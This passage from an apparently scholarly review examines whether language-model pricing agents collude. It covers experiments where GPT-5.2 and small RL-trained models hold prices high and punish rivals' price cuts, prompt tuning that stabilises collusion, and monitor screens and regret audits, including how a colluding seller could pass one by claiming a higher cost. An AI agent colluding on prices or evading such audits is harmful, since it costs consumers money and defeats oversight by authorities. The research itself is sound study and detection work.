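Several differences remain, and nobody has tested them separately. Keppo and colleagues' agents reasoned at length, knew their exact discount factor and saw 100 rounds of history, while Lee's barely reasoned, were given only the phrase "over the long run" instead of a discount factor, and saw 20 rounds. Lee's runs also ended after 200 rounds, when Keppo and colleagues' four-seller markets typically had not yet settled. The 200-round limit probably matters less than this comparison suggests, because most of Lee's markets that settled did so within 30 rounds, and a 300-round pilot with single-model markets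 gave nearly the same results.

Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, going from two sellers to four lowered the profit index by about 0.34 (calculated from average prices). In Lee's markets, replacing Claude with DeepSeek lowered it by 0.55.

### A newer model, and an instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated four of their two-seller conditions with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, in five runs each. They then added an instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how to do so. The profit index below is calculated from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charged the average price.

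| Sellers | Price | Profit index | Price when told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Two patient, unequal data | 2.09 | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| Two impatient | 1.05 | −1.75 | 1.03 |

Keppo and colleagues say these results confirm their earlier ones, because the price was highest with two patient sellers and lower when the sellers differed. But the sellers that differed earned more profit. Two patient sellers charged so much more than the monopoly price of 1.92 that they lost most of the benefit of colluding. An impatient or poorly informed partner brought the price down towards the monopoly level, and the pair earned nearly as much as a full cartel. Customers paid less when the sellers differed, but the differences did not break up a cartel.

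The impatient pair also priced too low. A seller who cares only about current profit should charge 1.47 in this market, but these agents charged barely more than the unit cost of 1. They may have applied the textbook result that sellers of identical products price at cost, which doesn't hold here because the products differ.

When patient sellers were instructed not to collude, their prices fell from 2.31 to 1.04, far below the competitive level. With unequal data, prices ended just under that level. The written ban in the market-division experiment had hardly changed anything, so the effect of such an instruction varies with the model, the market or the wording. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms have little reason to add the instruction and that an authority could hardly check whether they had. A firm whose agent sold at 1.04 would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so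 it would soon remove the instruction.

### Runs in which prices fell

*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, an undated blog post by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues from the consultancy Keystone, reports a small contrary result. They repeated the two-seller game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, using the wording of the profit prompt that had led to the highest prices with GPT-4. They ran eight markets per model for 3,000 rounds, ten times as long as the original. Prices gradually fell with both models. With o3-mini, prices reached the Nash price within 500 to 700 rounds. With GPT-4o, prices took longer and sometimes had not reached it by the end.

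Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models adjust to competition faster and are less likely to keep prices high. Later results don't support this as a general rule, since GPT-5.2 is more capable than GPT-4o or o3-mini and still priced well above the Nash level. GPT-4o is also a poor test subject because, as the sole seller, it found the most profitable price in only 33% of its runs, compared with 100% for o3-mini.

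The length of the runs is a more serious challenge. If the original experiment had used o3-mini and stopped at 300 rounds, it would have ended before prices reached the competitive level. Nobody has published a 3,000-round run with GPT-5.2, so its high prices could also be temporary. Even temporary high prices could last a long time, because a shop that changes its prices once a day would need 16 months to two years to get through 500 to 700 rounds.

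Comparisons between models would be easier to interpret if every study first checked whether the agents were competent at pricing. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) turns the pricing game into a standard test that includes this check. It scores how far each model leans towards collusion or competition, and adds two scores to help judge whether that result is meaningful. The competency score measures how well the model does at the same or a very similar task with a single clear goal. The reliability score measures whether its choices are consistent or mostly noise. These checks are useful because high prices can arise without any sign of skill, as they did in Lee's GPT-5 nano markets.

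*EconEvals* covers models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally scored higher on competency and reliability across its three tests of this kind, so their behaviour is more likely to reflect a stable tendency. In a separate pricing task with one seller and changing demand, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best and GPT-4o was one of the two weakest models. This is another reason to give Keystone's GPT-4o runs little weight.

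Fish and colleagues also reworded one of the three tests, a choice between money now and more money later, in 36 ways and found that the scores hardly changed. This doesn't show that a model's pricing is equally robust, and the GPT-4 experiment with two prompts suggests that it isn't.

### Prompts tuned for profit

A firm may let software improve its prompts instead of writing them by hand. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested what this does to prices. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed for 30 rounds in each of four markets with slowly changing demand. Both had a basic prompt about maximising profit, plus an extra section of advice that started out empty. The tuning worked as follows:

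1. The agents played all four markets with the current advice.
2. Another language model read the records of both sellers and rewrote the advice to raise their total profit.
3. The new advice had to be general. It couldn't contain specific prices, and the rules forbade using it to pass secrets between the sellers.
4. Both agents received the same new advice and played again, for three rounds of rewriting in all.

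Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing. The change in profit was significant by the third rewrite (p = 0.03). The pattern carried over to four new markets with different demand.

Total profit did not change significantly. The agents had priced above the Nash level from the start, and the tuning mainly made their prices less erratic and divided the profit more evenly. The results are not evidence that it raised prices. The changes could still matter a great deal to a real cartel, which might otherwise break up over how to divide the profit.

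The advice never mentions cooperation. After the first rewrite, it was to think about one's price relative to the rival's. The second rewrite added that when competitors' prices drift upward, the agent should "ratchet" upward too. The third included advice not to match a rival's price exactly or be the most expensive seller. A lawyer would see ordinary business advice, some of which favours pricing below the rival.

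The agents' collusion still wasn't fully spontaneous. No person asked for high prices, but the final prompt suggested following a rival's price increases, and the rewriting model had written it to increase the sellers' joint profit. Both sellers also got the same text from a source that had seen both firms' records. Real competitors would need something like a shared consultant to do this. Tian didn't run a fairer test, in which each firm would tune its own prompt on its own records and profit. If prices still became stable in that test, ordinary prompt tuning would be a much more worrying route to collusion.

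### No public data from real markets

More simulations could settle many of these questions, but they can't show which models, prompts and data competing firms use. Keppo and colleagues note that pricing with language models is too recent to have produced public data on any scale. In a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop, but one shop can't show how competing agents treat each other.

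The best field evidence is still about older pricing software. At German petrol stations, for example, margins rose only after both local rivals had adopted pricing algorithms. To repeat that study for language models, researchers would need to know which sellers use one, when they started, and whether it sees their rivals' prices, but posted prices don't include this information.

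## Are the high prices enforced, or do they only look like a cartel?

A price index can't show whether anyone is enforcing a price. Suppose two sellers in the standard market both charge 1.81, which gives an index of 0.75, and then one cuts its price. The other might start a price war, match the cut or keep charging 1.81. If it keeps charging 1.81, nothing stops the first seller from cutting.

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring correlations between the sellers' prices and by rewriting the agents' plans. Neither method shows how a rival would respond to a real price cut. In October 2026, Tran and Yu published an audit that forces a price cut and records the response. Most of the language-model agents they tested either ignored the cut or responded no more strongly than a short-sighted seller would.

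### How prices can be high without a cartel

A seller may apply a fixed markup. If it always charges twice its cost, its price in the standard market is 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price of 1.92. Two such sellers each earn about 1.5 times the Nash profit, as much as an effective cartel would, without responding to each other's prices.

An agent may also favor particular numbers. A change of currency shouldn't affect the price index. But when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten for agents based on Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the index fell from 0.85, which looks like a near-perfect cartel, to −0.09, which is slightly below the competitive level.

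Agents may also set high prices because they misread the market. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, charged more than 3 on average when given the profit prompt from the GPT-4 experiment. At that price, both sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and either could have earned far more by charging less.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

The main test in the audit works like this:

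1. Two agents play the pricing game as usual until the experimenter pauses it.
2. The experimenter copies the whole market, including the price history, both agents' notes and the random seeds for all future replies.
3. In the copy, the experimenter replaces one agent's next price with a lower one. This is either 10% below its current price or the price that would earn it the most in that round.
4. Both versions continue for another four to eight rounds without further interference.
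5. The experimenter measures how much lower the rival's price is in the copy than in the original, and divides this by the size of the cut.
6. The experimenter also compares the cheating agent's total profit in the two versions, with slightly less weight on later rounds, to see whether the cut paid.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the response is the rival's 0.18 difference divided by the 0.18 cut, or 1. The response is 0 if the rival ignores the cut and 2 if it drops to 1.45.

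The seeds matter because a language model generates text partly at random, so two runs of the same market would diverge even if nobody interfered. With shared seeds, the agents in both versions should give the same answers until the cut changes what they see. Tran and Yu checked this by copying markets without forcing any change. Models run on their own computers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, but a model reached through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23–45%, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer. This adds noise to the results for OpenAI's models but doesn't bias them.

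### Why a partial response is not punishment

The regressions on past prices couldn't prove punishment because a seller that cares only about the current round also follows a rival's cut. The demand formula shows how far. In the standard market, the seller's most profitable price satisfies

$$(p - c)(1 - q) = \mu$$

where $p$ is its price, $c$ its unit cost, $q$ its share of potential customers and $\mu$ the measure of how different the products seem. A rival's cut lowers $q$, so the margin $p-c$ has to shrink.

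An agent that considers only the current round's profit also lowers its price when a rival does, so a response counts as evidence of punishment only if it is clearly larger than this short-sighted one. For example, when the rival cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63, the most profitable price for a single round falls from about 1.62 to about 1.54. That drop is 0.077, or 0.43 of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu put the short-sighted response at between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

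The demand formula also shows what the seller that cuts to 1.63 for one round would gain or lose, assuming it returns to 1.81 straight afterwards:

| Rival's reply in the next round | Response | Cheating seller's gain, as a share of one round's Nash profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 0 | +18% |
| Follows as a short-sighted seller would | 0.43 | about 0% |
| Matches the cut in full | 1 | −24% |

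Even a short-sighted reply removes the whole gain from this price cut, so when Tran and Yu judge agents at cartel-like prices, they rely mainly on the size of the response and less on whether the cut lost money.

### Placebos, positive controls and changes of scale

The placebo agents have no reason to enforce a cartel, for example because their instructions say that only the current round's profit counts. If they charge as much as the ordinary agents and respond as strongly to a price cut, punishment is an unlikely explanation for the ordinary agents' prices. The price index of the Qwen3-8B agents was 1.86 with the ordinary goal and 2.16 with the short-sighted one, so concern about future retaliation probably wasn't what kept their prices high.

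The positive controls test whether the audit would detect agents that do punish price cuts. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B agents to charge the monopoly price and to answer any substantial cut with a round at the Nash price. These agents had a response of 1.72, and a cheater lost about two rounds' worth of Nash profit. Q-learning programs, which Calvano and colleagues had already shown to punish cheating, had a response of 1.30.

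Changing the scale can expose a fixed rule, as changing the currency did with Phi-4. The effect is even larger in a trading market that Tran and Yu also used, based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Two informed traders know what an asset is worth. Their orders push the price towards that value and reduce their own profit, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Other people trade at random, and more random trading lets the informed traders buy or sell more without moving the price.

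Two Qwen3-8B traders ordered 0.80 units for each unit of value in a thin market and 0.93 in a market with four times as much random trading. The competitive amounts are 0.35 and 1.41. On a collusion index where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, the traders went from −5.10 to 1.37, though their behavior hardly changed. The index rose because the benchmarks went from below the traders' orders to above them, not because the traders became more collusive.

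Trading agents that had not been told to punish showed no sign of doing so. Two of 140 tests showed a response significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce.

### What the prompted pricing agents did

Tran and Yu tested nine language models as pricing agents without training them for the game. For the first seven rows of the table below, they used a short prompt of their own and forced a cut to the most profitable price for that round. For the last three, they used the profit prompt from the GPT-4 experiment and forced a cut of 10%.

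| Agent | Price index | Price index with all prices ×10 | Rival's response to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | about 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
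| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | not tested | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | not tested | 1.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, though four or five of these agents look like cartels if judged by price alone. For six of the first seven, the index changed with the currency, and most of them responded less to a price cut than a short-sighted seller would. Qwen3-32B responded slightly more, but its short-sighted placebo did the same (0.48), so the response probably wasn't an attempt to deter cheating. The two gpt-oss models priced near the Nash level and had little to enforce.

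Agents that wrote about retaliation did not always retaliate. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate.

These results don't show whether GPT-4's high prices were enforced, because Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek's full-size models. The forced price cuts also lasted only one round, so the audit could miss an agent that tolerates a brief cut but punishes a lasting one.

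### How strong is the evidence about GPT-5.2?

Only two of GPT-5.2's eight markets settled at cartel-like prices. Tran and Yu forced three 10% price cuts in each of the eight. The rival's average response was 1.01, far above the 0.37 they would expect from a short-sighted seller. Cuts in the same market are not independent, but the response was still at least 0.77 when each market counted as one observation. When given a short-sighted goal, the same model priced at the Nash level and had a response of 0.45.

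The other type of cut, to the most profitable price for one round, gave a similar average response (1.04). But with one observation per market, the results varied too much to rule out a short-sighted reply. Neither type of cut clearly lost money.

Tran and Yu then rebuilt the two cartel-like markets from their saved histories and forced six more cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts almost exactly, with average responses of 0.99 and 1.01. In one of these markets both firms charged 1.81, and one agent wrote in its plan that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". After five of the six cuts in that market, both prices returned to their usual level one round after the rival matched.

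In the most informative check, the researchers limited the agents' goal in the 1.81 market to the current round but kept their history and notes, including the rule about matching cuts. The rival's response fell to 0.40, about what short-sighted pricing would produce. The model therefore needed more than the written rule to match a cut; future profit had to count too, as one would expect if it was matching to protect the high price. But this check used only four cuts in one market, which the researchers had picked because its prices were high.

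Matching a rival's price cut can be an effective punishment in this market. Under the demand formula, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 could not profit from cutting its price from 1.81 by any amount if its rival always matched the cut a round later, however long the cut lasted. Matching was a much weaker punishment on Andon Labs' vending street because a one-cent cut took every customer.

Firms may be able to enforce a price that lowers their own profits. In another of the eight markets, both firms settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and earned only 61% of the Nash profit. Both firms' final plans included rules for responding to price cuts. If the firms followed these rules, they were discouraging each other from price cuts that would have helped them both.

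### What small models learned from different rivals

Firms may also train a pricing agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn more. Tran and Yu did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that at first priced far above the monopoly level and ignored its rival. It trained against one of three opponents:

- A copy of itself.
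- A matching program that always charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round.
- A cheating program that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half the rounds. If the model answered with a costly price war, the program stopped cheating for ten rounds.

After training, the researchers paired each model with its own copy and forced a 10% cut. The results for the first training run of each kind were:

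| Trained against | Price | Profit relative to Nash | Rival's response | Cheating seller's gain, as a share of one round's Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −8% |
| The matching program | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +39% |
| The cheating program | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −18% |

The model that trained with a copy of itself learned to add 0.50 to its cost and ignore its rival. The one that trained against the matching program learned not to cut its price, because the program matched every cut a round later. It never learned to punish price cuts, because the program never cut first. Two copies of this model therefore keep their prices high, even though either could profit by undercutting the other.

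Training against the cheating program taught the model to match price cuts. It learned this only because matching earned more in the next round. When it played against a copy of itself, matching also made cheating unprofitable. The two kinds of pair charge the same price and earn almost the same profit. A regression couldn't separate them either, because their prices almost never move unless someone forces a change.

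Tran and Yu put a model that had learned to match price cuts in the same market as one that had not. Both still charged 2.00, but only the first enforced that price. Undercutting the first model lost a rival 49% of one round's Nash profit, while undercutting the second gained the rival 40%.

The enforcement was fragile. It emerged in four of nine training runs against the cheating program, and only narrowly in two of those. In three more runs, the copies held a high price, but a seller could still raise its profit by cutting its price 10%. In the other two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Even in pairs that enforced the high price, only large cuts reduced the profit of the seller that made them. A 5% cut from 2.00 brings the price to 1.90, which is closer to the monopoly price, so it can raise profit even if the rival matches it.

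None of the models learned the price war, although it would have earned more than matching. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries, and in each run the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. When the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a price war, the model learned to wage it in all four runs. But in three of those runs, its copies used it mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced it.

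An agent that prices low may still be able to enforce a high price. In one run with the larger Qwen3-4B, the copies priced near the Nash level and matched every cut in full. After the researchers held both copies' prices at 2.00 for eight rounds, the copies matched a cut from that price just as fully. The agents seem to defend whatever the current price is, so a temporary shock that raised prices might have lasting effects.

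### Did Q-learning programs really punish?

Until 2026, the best evidence that pricing algorithms enforce high prices came from the forced price cut in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 new pairs of algorithms in the same market and found the same result. The average price index was 0.67, prices returned to their old pattern after a cut in 98% of pairs, and the cut lost money in 92%.

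They then stopped the programs from learning and tested whether punishment was the right explanation. When they forced one program to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own, from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same response in 2024, and Tran and Yu also found it. It would be odd for a cartel to punish a rival for charging more, though in theory it could punish any departure from the agreed price, up or down.

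The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of enforcement than it looks. Once learning stops, each of the 225 situations a pair can face leads to only one next situation, so the pair must eventually settle at fixed prices or repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same fixed prices or the same cycle, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Random tables also returned to their old price 70% of the time, though they took about 14 rounds instead of five.

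Two more tests suggest that the programs had not learned a general strategy for cooperating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut it, and they never got the high price back. When programs from different training runs competed, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse, but their programs were still learning and partly recovered.

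The most serious challenge to the claim that the high prices are enforced is evidence that the programs could have earned more by deviating. The forced price cut lasts one round, after which the program returns to its learned behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each partner's fixed table. It earned 17.5% more on average than keeping to the learned behaviour, and in all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by switching. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs never tried the deviations that would have been more profitable.

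This is a demanding test, because a real competitor would have to know its rival's whole table to calculate that sequence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained most of their programs for a fixed period, while the 2020 experiment trained its programs until their choices were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the 2020 rule on five pairs, the gain fell to 10.4%, so the training method may explain some of the result but probably not all.

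The two 2026 audits therefore classify the same programs differently because they apply different tests. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it makes a one-round price cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Q-learning programs pass this test but fail a stricter one that requires every possible deviation to be unprofitable. GPT-5.2 has passed only the easier test. A cheater would gain nothing at 1.81 against a rival that always matched its price, but GPT-5.2 agents rewrite their rules as they play, and a patient rival might find a way to exploit them.

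### Does it matter why prices are high?

Keppo and colleagues argue that whether the high prices are enforced matters little, because consumers pay them either way. Authorities can't observe how executives reason, and they pursue human cartels for their conduct. Since nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at a price, Keppo and colleagues consider measuring outcomes the only practical option for now. They look for prices that settle and stay above the Nash level.

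They are right about the harm, and the outcome is the right measure of whether customers have lost money. But the forced cut shows that an experimenter can also measure how an agent behaves after a rival cheats. That behavior is conduct too, and observing it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model. The two criteria would classify both pairs that charged 2.00 as collusive, even though only one enforced the price.

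In their own experiments, the DeepSeek agents had to find the right price as the only seller before they competed, which makes it less likely that they misread the market. Prices were also higher when the agents were patient, which a fixed markup can't explain. This comparison serves as a control and makes strategic pricing more plausible for those agents than for most of the open models in the audit, but it doesn't show that either seller would have punished a price cut.

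The cause of a high price matters most when someone tries to lower it. If two sellers charge twice their cost out of habit, hiding their prices from each other won't change what they charge, because neither was using that information. But a competitor that tries a lower price will make money and has reason to keep it, so prices may fall without intervention. An authority could speed this up by getting firms to test their agents against the most profitable price.

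If sellers match each other's price cuts, a seller that tries a lower price loses money and raises it again, so waiting for competition to bring prices down won't help. Hiding or delaying price information might help, because a seller can't match a cut it doesn't see. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data sharing for a similar reason, and their proposal makes most sense if the high prices depend on sellers reacting to each other.

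For Q-learning pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest a different remedy, which is to break up the pairing, for example by having a new competitor enter or a firm retrain its software. This would lower prices at first, but programs that keep learning can return to high prices with the new partner. It would do less against two copies of a language model that both charge twice their cost, since a third copy would charge the same.

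Tran and Yu acknowledge that the distinction between enforced high prices and a bad pricing habit is less sharp for language models than for human cartels, because changing the prompt can end either one. In their tests, GPT-5.2 stopped matching price cuts when they told it, in one sentence, to count only the current round's profit. But a firm would have little reason to add that sentence, just as it would have little reason to add an instruction not to collude.

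## What could a monitor look for in prices, bids and market shares?

Marketplaces and antitrust authorities usually can't read a seller's prompt or copy its agent. They have to use posted prices, and sometimes bids and sales, to decide which markets to examine more closely. For that they need signatures, patterns that are more common when agents collude than when they compete. The experiments suggest at least seven, and each also has an innocent explanation.

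### Seven candidate signatures

| Signature | What it looks like | Data needed | Experiment | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price above a cost-based benchmark | Prices stay well above what competition would produce at the sellers' costs | Prices, costs, and how customers react to prices | Fish and colleagues: GPT-4 with either prompt | The products differ more than the monitor assumed, or sellers apply a fixed markup |
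| Rigid or converging prices | Sellers arrive at the same price and stop changing it | Posted prices over time | Lee: four Claude or four Gemini agents | Costs are steady and competition has settled |
| Matched cut, then recovery | A rival matches a price cut, and both prices soon return | Frequent, time-stamped prices | Tran and Yu: GPT-5.2, after forced cuts | A short-sighted seller also follows cuts, or both sellers held a sale |
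| Steady leader and follower | One seller holds a high price and another stays just below it | Each seller's prices over time | Lee: Gemini and DeepSeek agents | The dearer product is better |
| Specialisation by product | Each seller almost stops selling what its rival sells | Sales by seller and product, and costs | Lin and colleagues: GPT-4o | Each seller makes what it can make most cheaply |
| Narrowing asks | Sellers' asks move closer together and stay high | All asks, including those that found no buyer | Agrawal and colleagues: GPT-4.1 sellers with messages | Sellers are learning the going price |
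| Turn-taking in winning bids | Bidders win in rotation | Every bid and bidder over many auctions | Mazur: sellers proposed it in their chat | A firm that has just won is busy and bids less keenly |

Even with data on every seller's costs, a monitor could mistake ordinary competition for a cartel if it misjudged how readily customers switch between products. In the standard pricing game, even the Nash price is 47% above cost, and it depends heavily on how different the products seem to customers. If two sellers both charge 1.81, they look like a cartel when the differentiation parameter μ is 0.25, as in the experiments, but 1.81 would be the Nash price if μ were 0.51.

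High prices in an agent's first few weeks are also poor evidence of collusion. Lee's Gemini and Claude agents all opened above the monopoly price, before seeing a rival's price.

Rigid prices are easy to observe, and when Lee's markets settled, all four sellers typically charged the same price to the cent. But rigidity was an unreliable guide to profit in these markets. Of the 120 markets without GPT agents, 102 settled but only 76 came near monopoly profit, so at least 26 settled without coming near it. Of the 100 markets with GPT agents, 23 came near monopoly profit but only 11 settled, so a monitor looking for rigid prices would have missed at least 12 near-monopoly markets.

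A monitor can see whether agents match price cuts only when one of them cuts its price. After round 30 of Lee's markets, a rival newly undercut a Claude agent about once every 164 rounds, which would be more than five months with daily pricing. The Claude agent lowered its own price in the next round after only 18% of these undercuts.

Converging asks are weak evidence of collusion unless the monitor also looks at the price level, because competition brings prices together too, as it did among Vernon Smith's human traders. Sellers can also collude without their asks being close together. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, the group that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers had more widely spread asks for the first third of the session, yet earned the most on average.

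The evidence for turn-taking is the weakest, because Mazur reported messages that proposed it but not how often winners alternated. Short runs of alternation also happen by chance. If two equally strong bidders compete in eight auctions, they alternate perfectly in one series out of 128. A monitor watching 10,000 such pairs would find about 78 that alternated perfectly by chance.

### How economists screen for human cartels

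Economists have looked for cartels in market data for decades. Structural screens identify markets where a cartel would be easy to run, for example because there are few bidders. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) reports that German Railways uses these screens on its own suppliers' markets. Behavioural screens look at what the firms do.

The best-known behavioural screen measures variance. *On suspicious tracks* lists several studies in which the coefficient of variation of the bids fell while a cartel was active. If four builders compete for a contract and bid 100, 104, 109 and 115, the coefficient of variation is 6.1%. If they rig the tender, the chosen winner might bid 118 and the others 124, 125 and 126, which lowers the coefficient to 2.9%.

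The spacing of the bids changes too. In the honest tender, the lowest bid is 4 below the next, about the same as the gaps between the losing bids. In the rigged one, the winning bid is 6 below the next, and the losing bids are 1 apart. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) suggests that cartels manipulate the gap between the two lowest bids to ensure that their chosen firm gets the contract.

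Structural-break screens search one market's price history for a date when the level or variability of prices changed abruptly without a matching change in costs or demand. The start or collapse of a cartel can cause such a break, but so can a new competitor or a factory fire.

Researchers now feed many screens into a machine-learning program trained on data from known cartels. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) reports that this method correctly classified, on average, at least nine in ten groups of bidders in Italy, Japan and Switzerland. However, typical values of the most important screens differed considerably between the countries, so a threshold that works in one may fail in another.

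A market's rules can also weaken a screen. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) found that most screens differed between collusive and other periods, but the number of bids was a poor screen in one market, probably because the rules required qualified power plants to take part.

### Which screens suit agents that settle quickly?

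A variance screen compares a period of stable prices with a normal one. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds, which is a month of daily pricing or just over a day of hourly pricing. After that, prices hardly moved, whether they were high or low. Prices varied much only at the start, while the agents were still trying them out, so a fall in variance shows little more than that the agents have stopped experimenting.

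The comparison could work better outside the laboratory, where costs change. The standard pricing game keeps costs constant, so even a competitive seller has no reason to change its price once it has found a good one. Shops that all keep their prices unchanged while their wholesale cost falls by a fifth would be more suspicious than shops that do so while their costs stay the same. Researchers could vary costs in the game to test whether colluding agents pass the changes on more slowly than competing ones.

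Structural-break screens work best for language-model agents if the monitor knows when each seller adopted its agent, because prices should change within a few dozen rounds of adoption. Adoption dates are hard to get. Assad and co-authors didn't have them for German petrol stations, and inferred them from abrupt changes in how the stations set prices. A monitor that did the same for language-model agents would also pick up each time a vendor replaced the model behind its pricing tool. Lee's Claude and DeepSeek markets had very different prices, so switching from one model to the other could cause a large break even if the firm's intentions hadn't changed.

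Screens for partial cartels are useful where only some sellers use agents. According to the electricity study, researchers calculate each screen for every possible group of three or four bids as well as for the whole tender, because a few colluding firms may barely affect the overall distribution. But ten bidders form 330 such groups, so testing each group separately with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce, on average, about 16 false alarms in a single tender with no collusion.

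Methods that assume perfectly rational bidders are the least suitable. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) argues that they generally produce too many false positives. They would probably produce even more with language-model agents, because the agents that Struski and colleagues put into Smith's market traded far from the competitive outcome without colluding.

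### Could the seller have done better in hindsight?

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither source code nor examples of past cartels. They start from the principle that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. The auditor takes each price that the seller charged and asks whether a different one would have earned more in the same rounds. The average profit that the seller missed is its calibrated regret:

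$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p^t)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p^t)) - (p^t-c)\,x^t(p^t)\Big]$$

Here $p^t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $c$ is its unit cost, $T$ is the number of rounds, $x^t(p)$ is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price $p$, and $\sigma$ is a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged 1.81, charge 1.62 instead". The auditor uses whichever rule would have earned the seller the most, and the seller passes if $R$ is close to zero.

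In the standard pricing game, two sellers who both charge 1.81 earn 0.328 each per round. Either would have earned 0.368 by charging 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.81. Each seller's regret, the extra profit it missed, is about 0.039, or 12% of its profit, so it fails a strict audit. If both charged the Nash price, their regret would be zero.

The rule needs to be able to replace each price separately, because an audit that compares a seller only with the best single price can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that recognises customers with little to spend and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the collusive price its rival also charges. No single price would have earned the seller more, so it would pass that audit. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

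The auditor also has to know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by requiring the seller's algorithm to post every possible price with some known probability. The auditor then counts a sale at a price with a 1% probability a hundred times, to make up for the rounds when the seller charged something else. An algorithm that would otherwise never vary its price can meet the requirement by occasionally picking a price at random. With ten possible prices and a minimum probability of 1% each, it would do so in one round out of ten.

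A monitor that sees only prices therefore can't run this audit. It also needs the quantities sold, the probability with which the seller chose each price and a plausible range for the seller's cost. The record may have to be very long. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices up to 2, all equally likely, which is the easiest case to audit. The paper's formula then gives about two billion rounds for a margin of error of 0.02 at 95% confidence. That margin is about half the regret at 1.81. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but Fish and colleagues' markets lasted 300.

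Language-model agents also fit the audit poorly because they tend to settle on one price and stay there, and normally nobody records the probability that they would have chosen another. (An agent that states a probability for each price, as some of those tested by Bichler and colleagues did, would supply this directly.) *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the seller use every price, but assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried. An agent that charged the Nash price in every round would probably still fail, because nothing in its record rules out that a slightly lower price would have doubled its sales.

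The 2025 paper also shows how a collusive seller can pass an audit. An auditor who doesn't know the seller's cost has to accept any plausible one. Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 and a price of 1.81 would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 1.39 plausible, because 1.81 would be a competitive price at that cost. In the paper's simulations, colluding Q-learning programs failed when the auditor had a narrow range for their cost and passed when the range extended far above their actual cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the particular trade.

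A failed audit doesn't establish collusion in the strict sense. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a seller may fail because its algorithm makes statistical mistakes or because it has learned a collusive strategy. Tran and Yu observed two kinds of trained pairs at a price of 2.00. One kind punished price cuts and the other ignored them, but every seller had the same regret of about 0.104 per round. The audit would correctly show that their prices weren't competitive, but not which pairs were enforcing those prices.

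### High prices without threats

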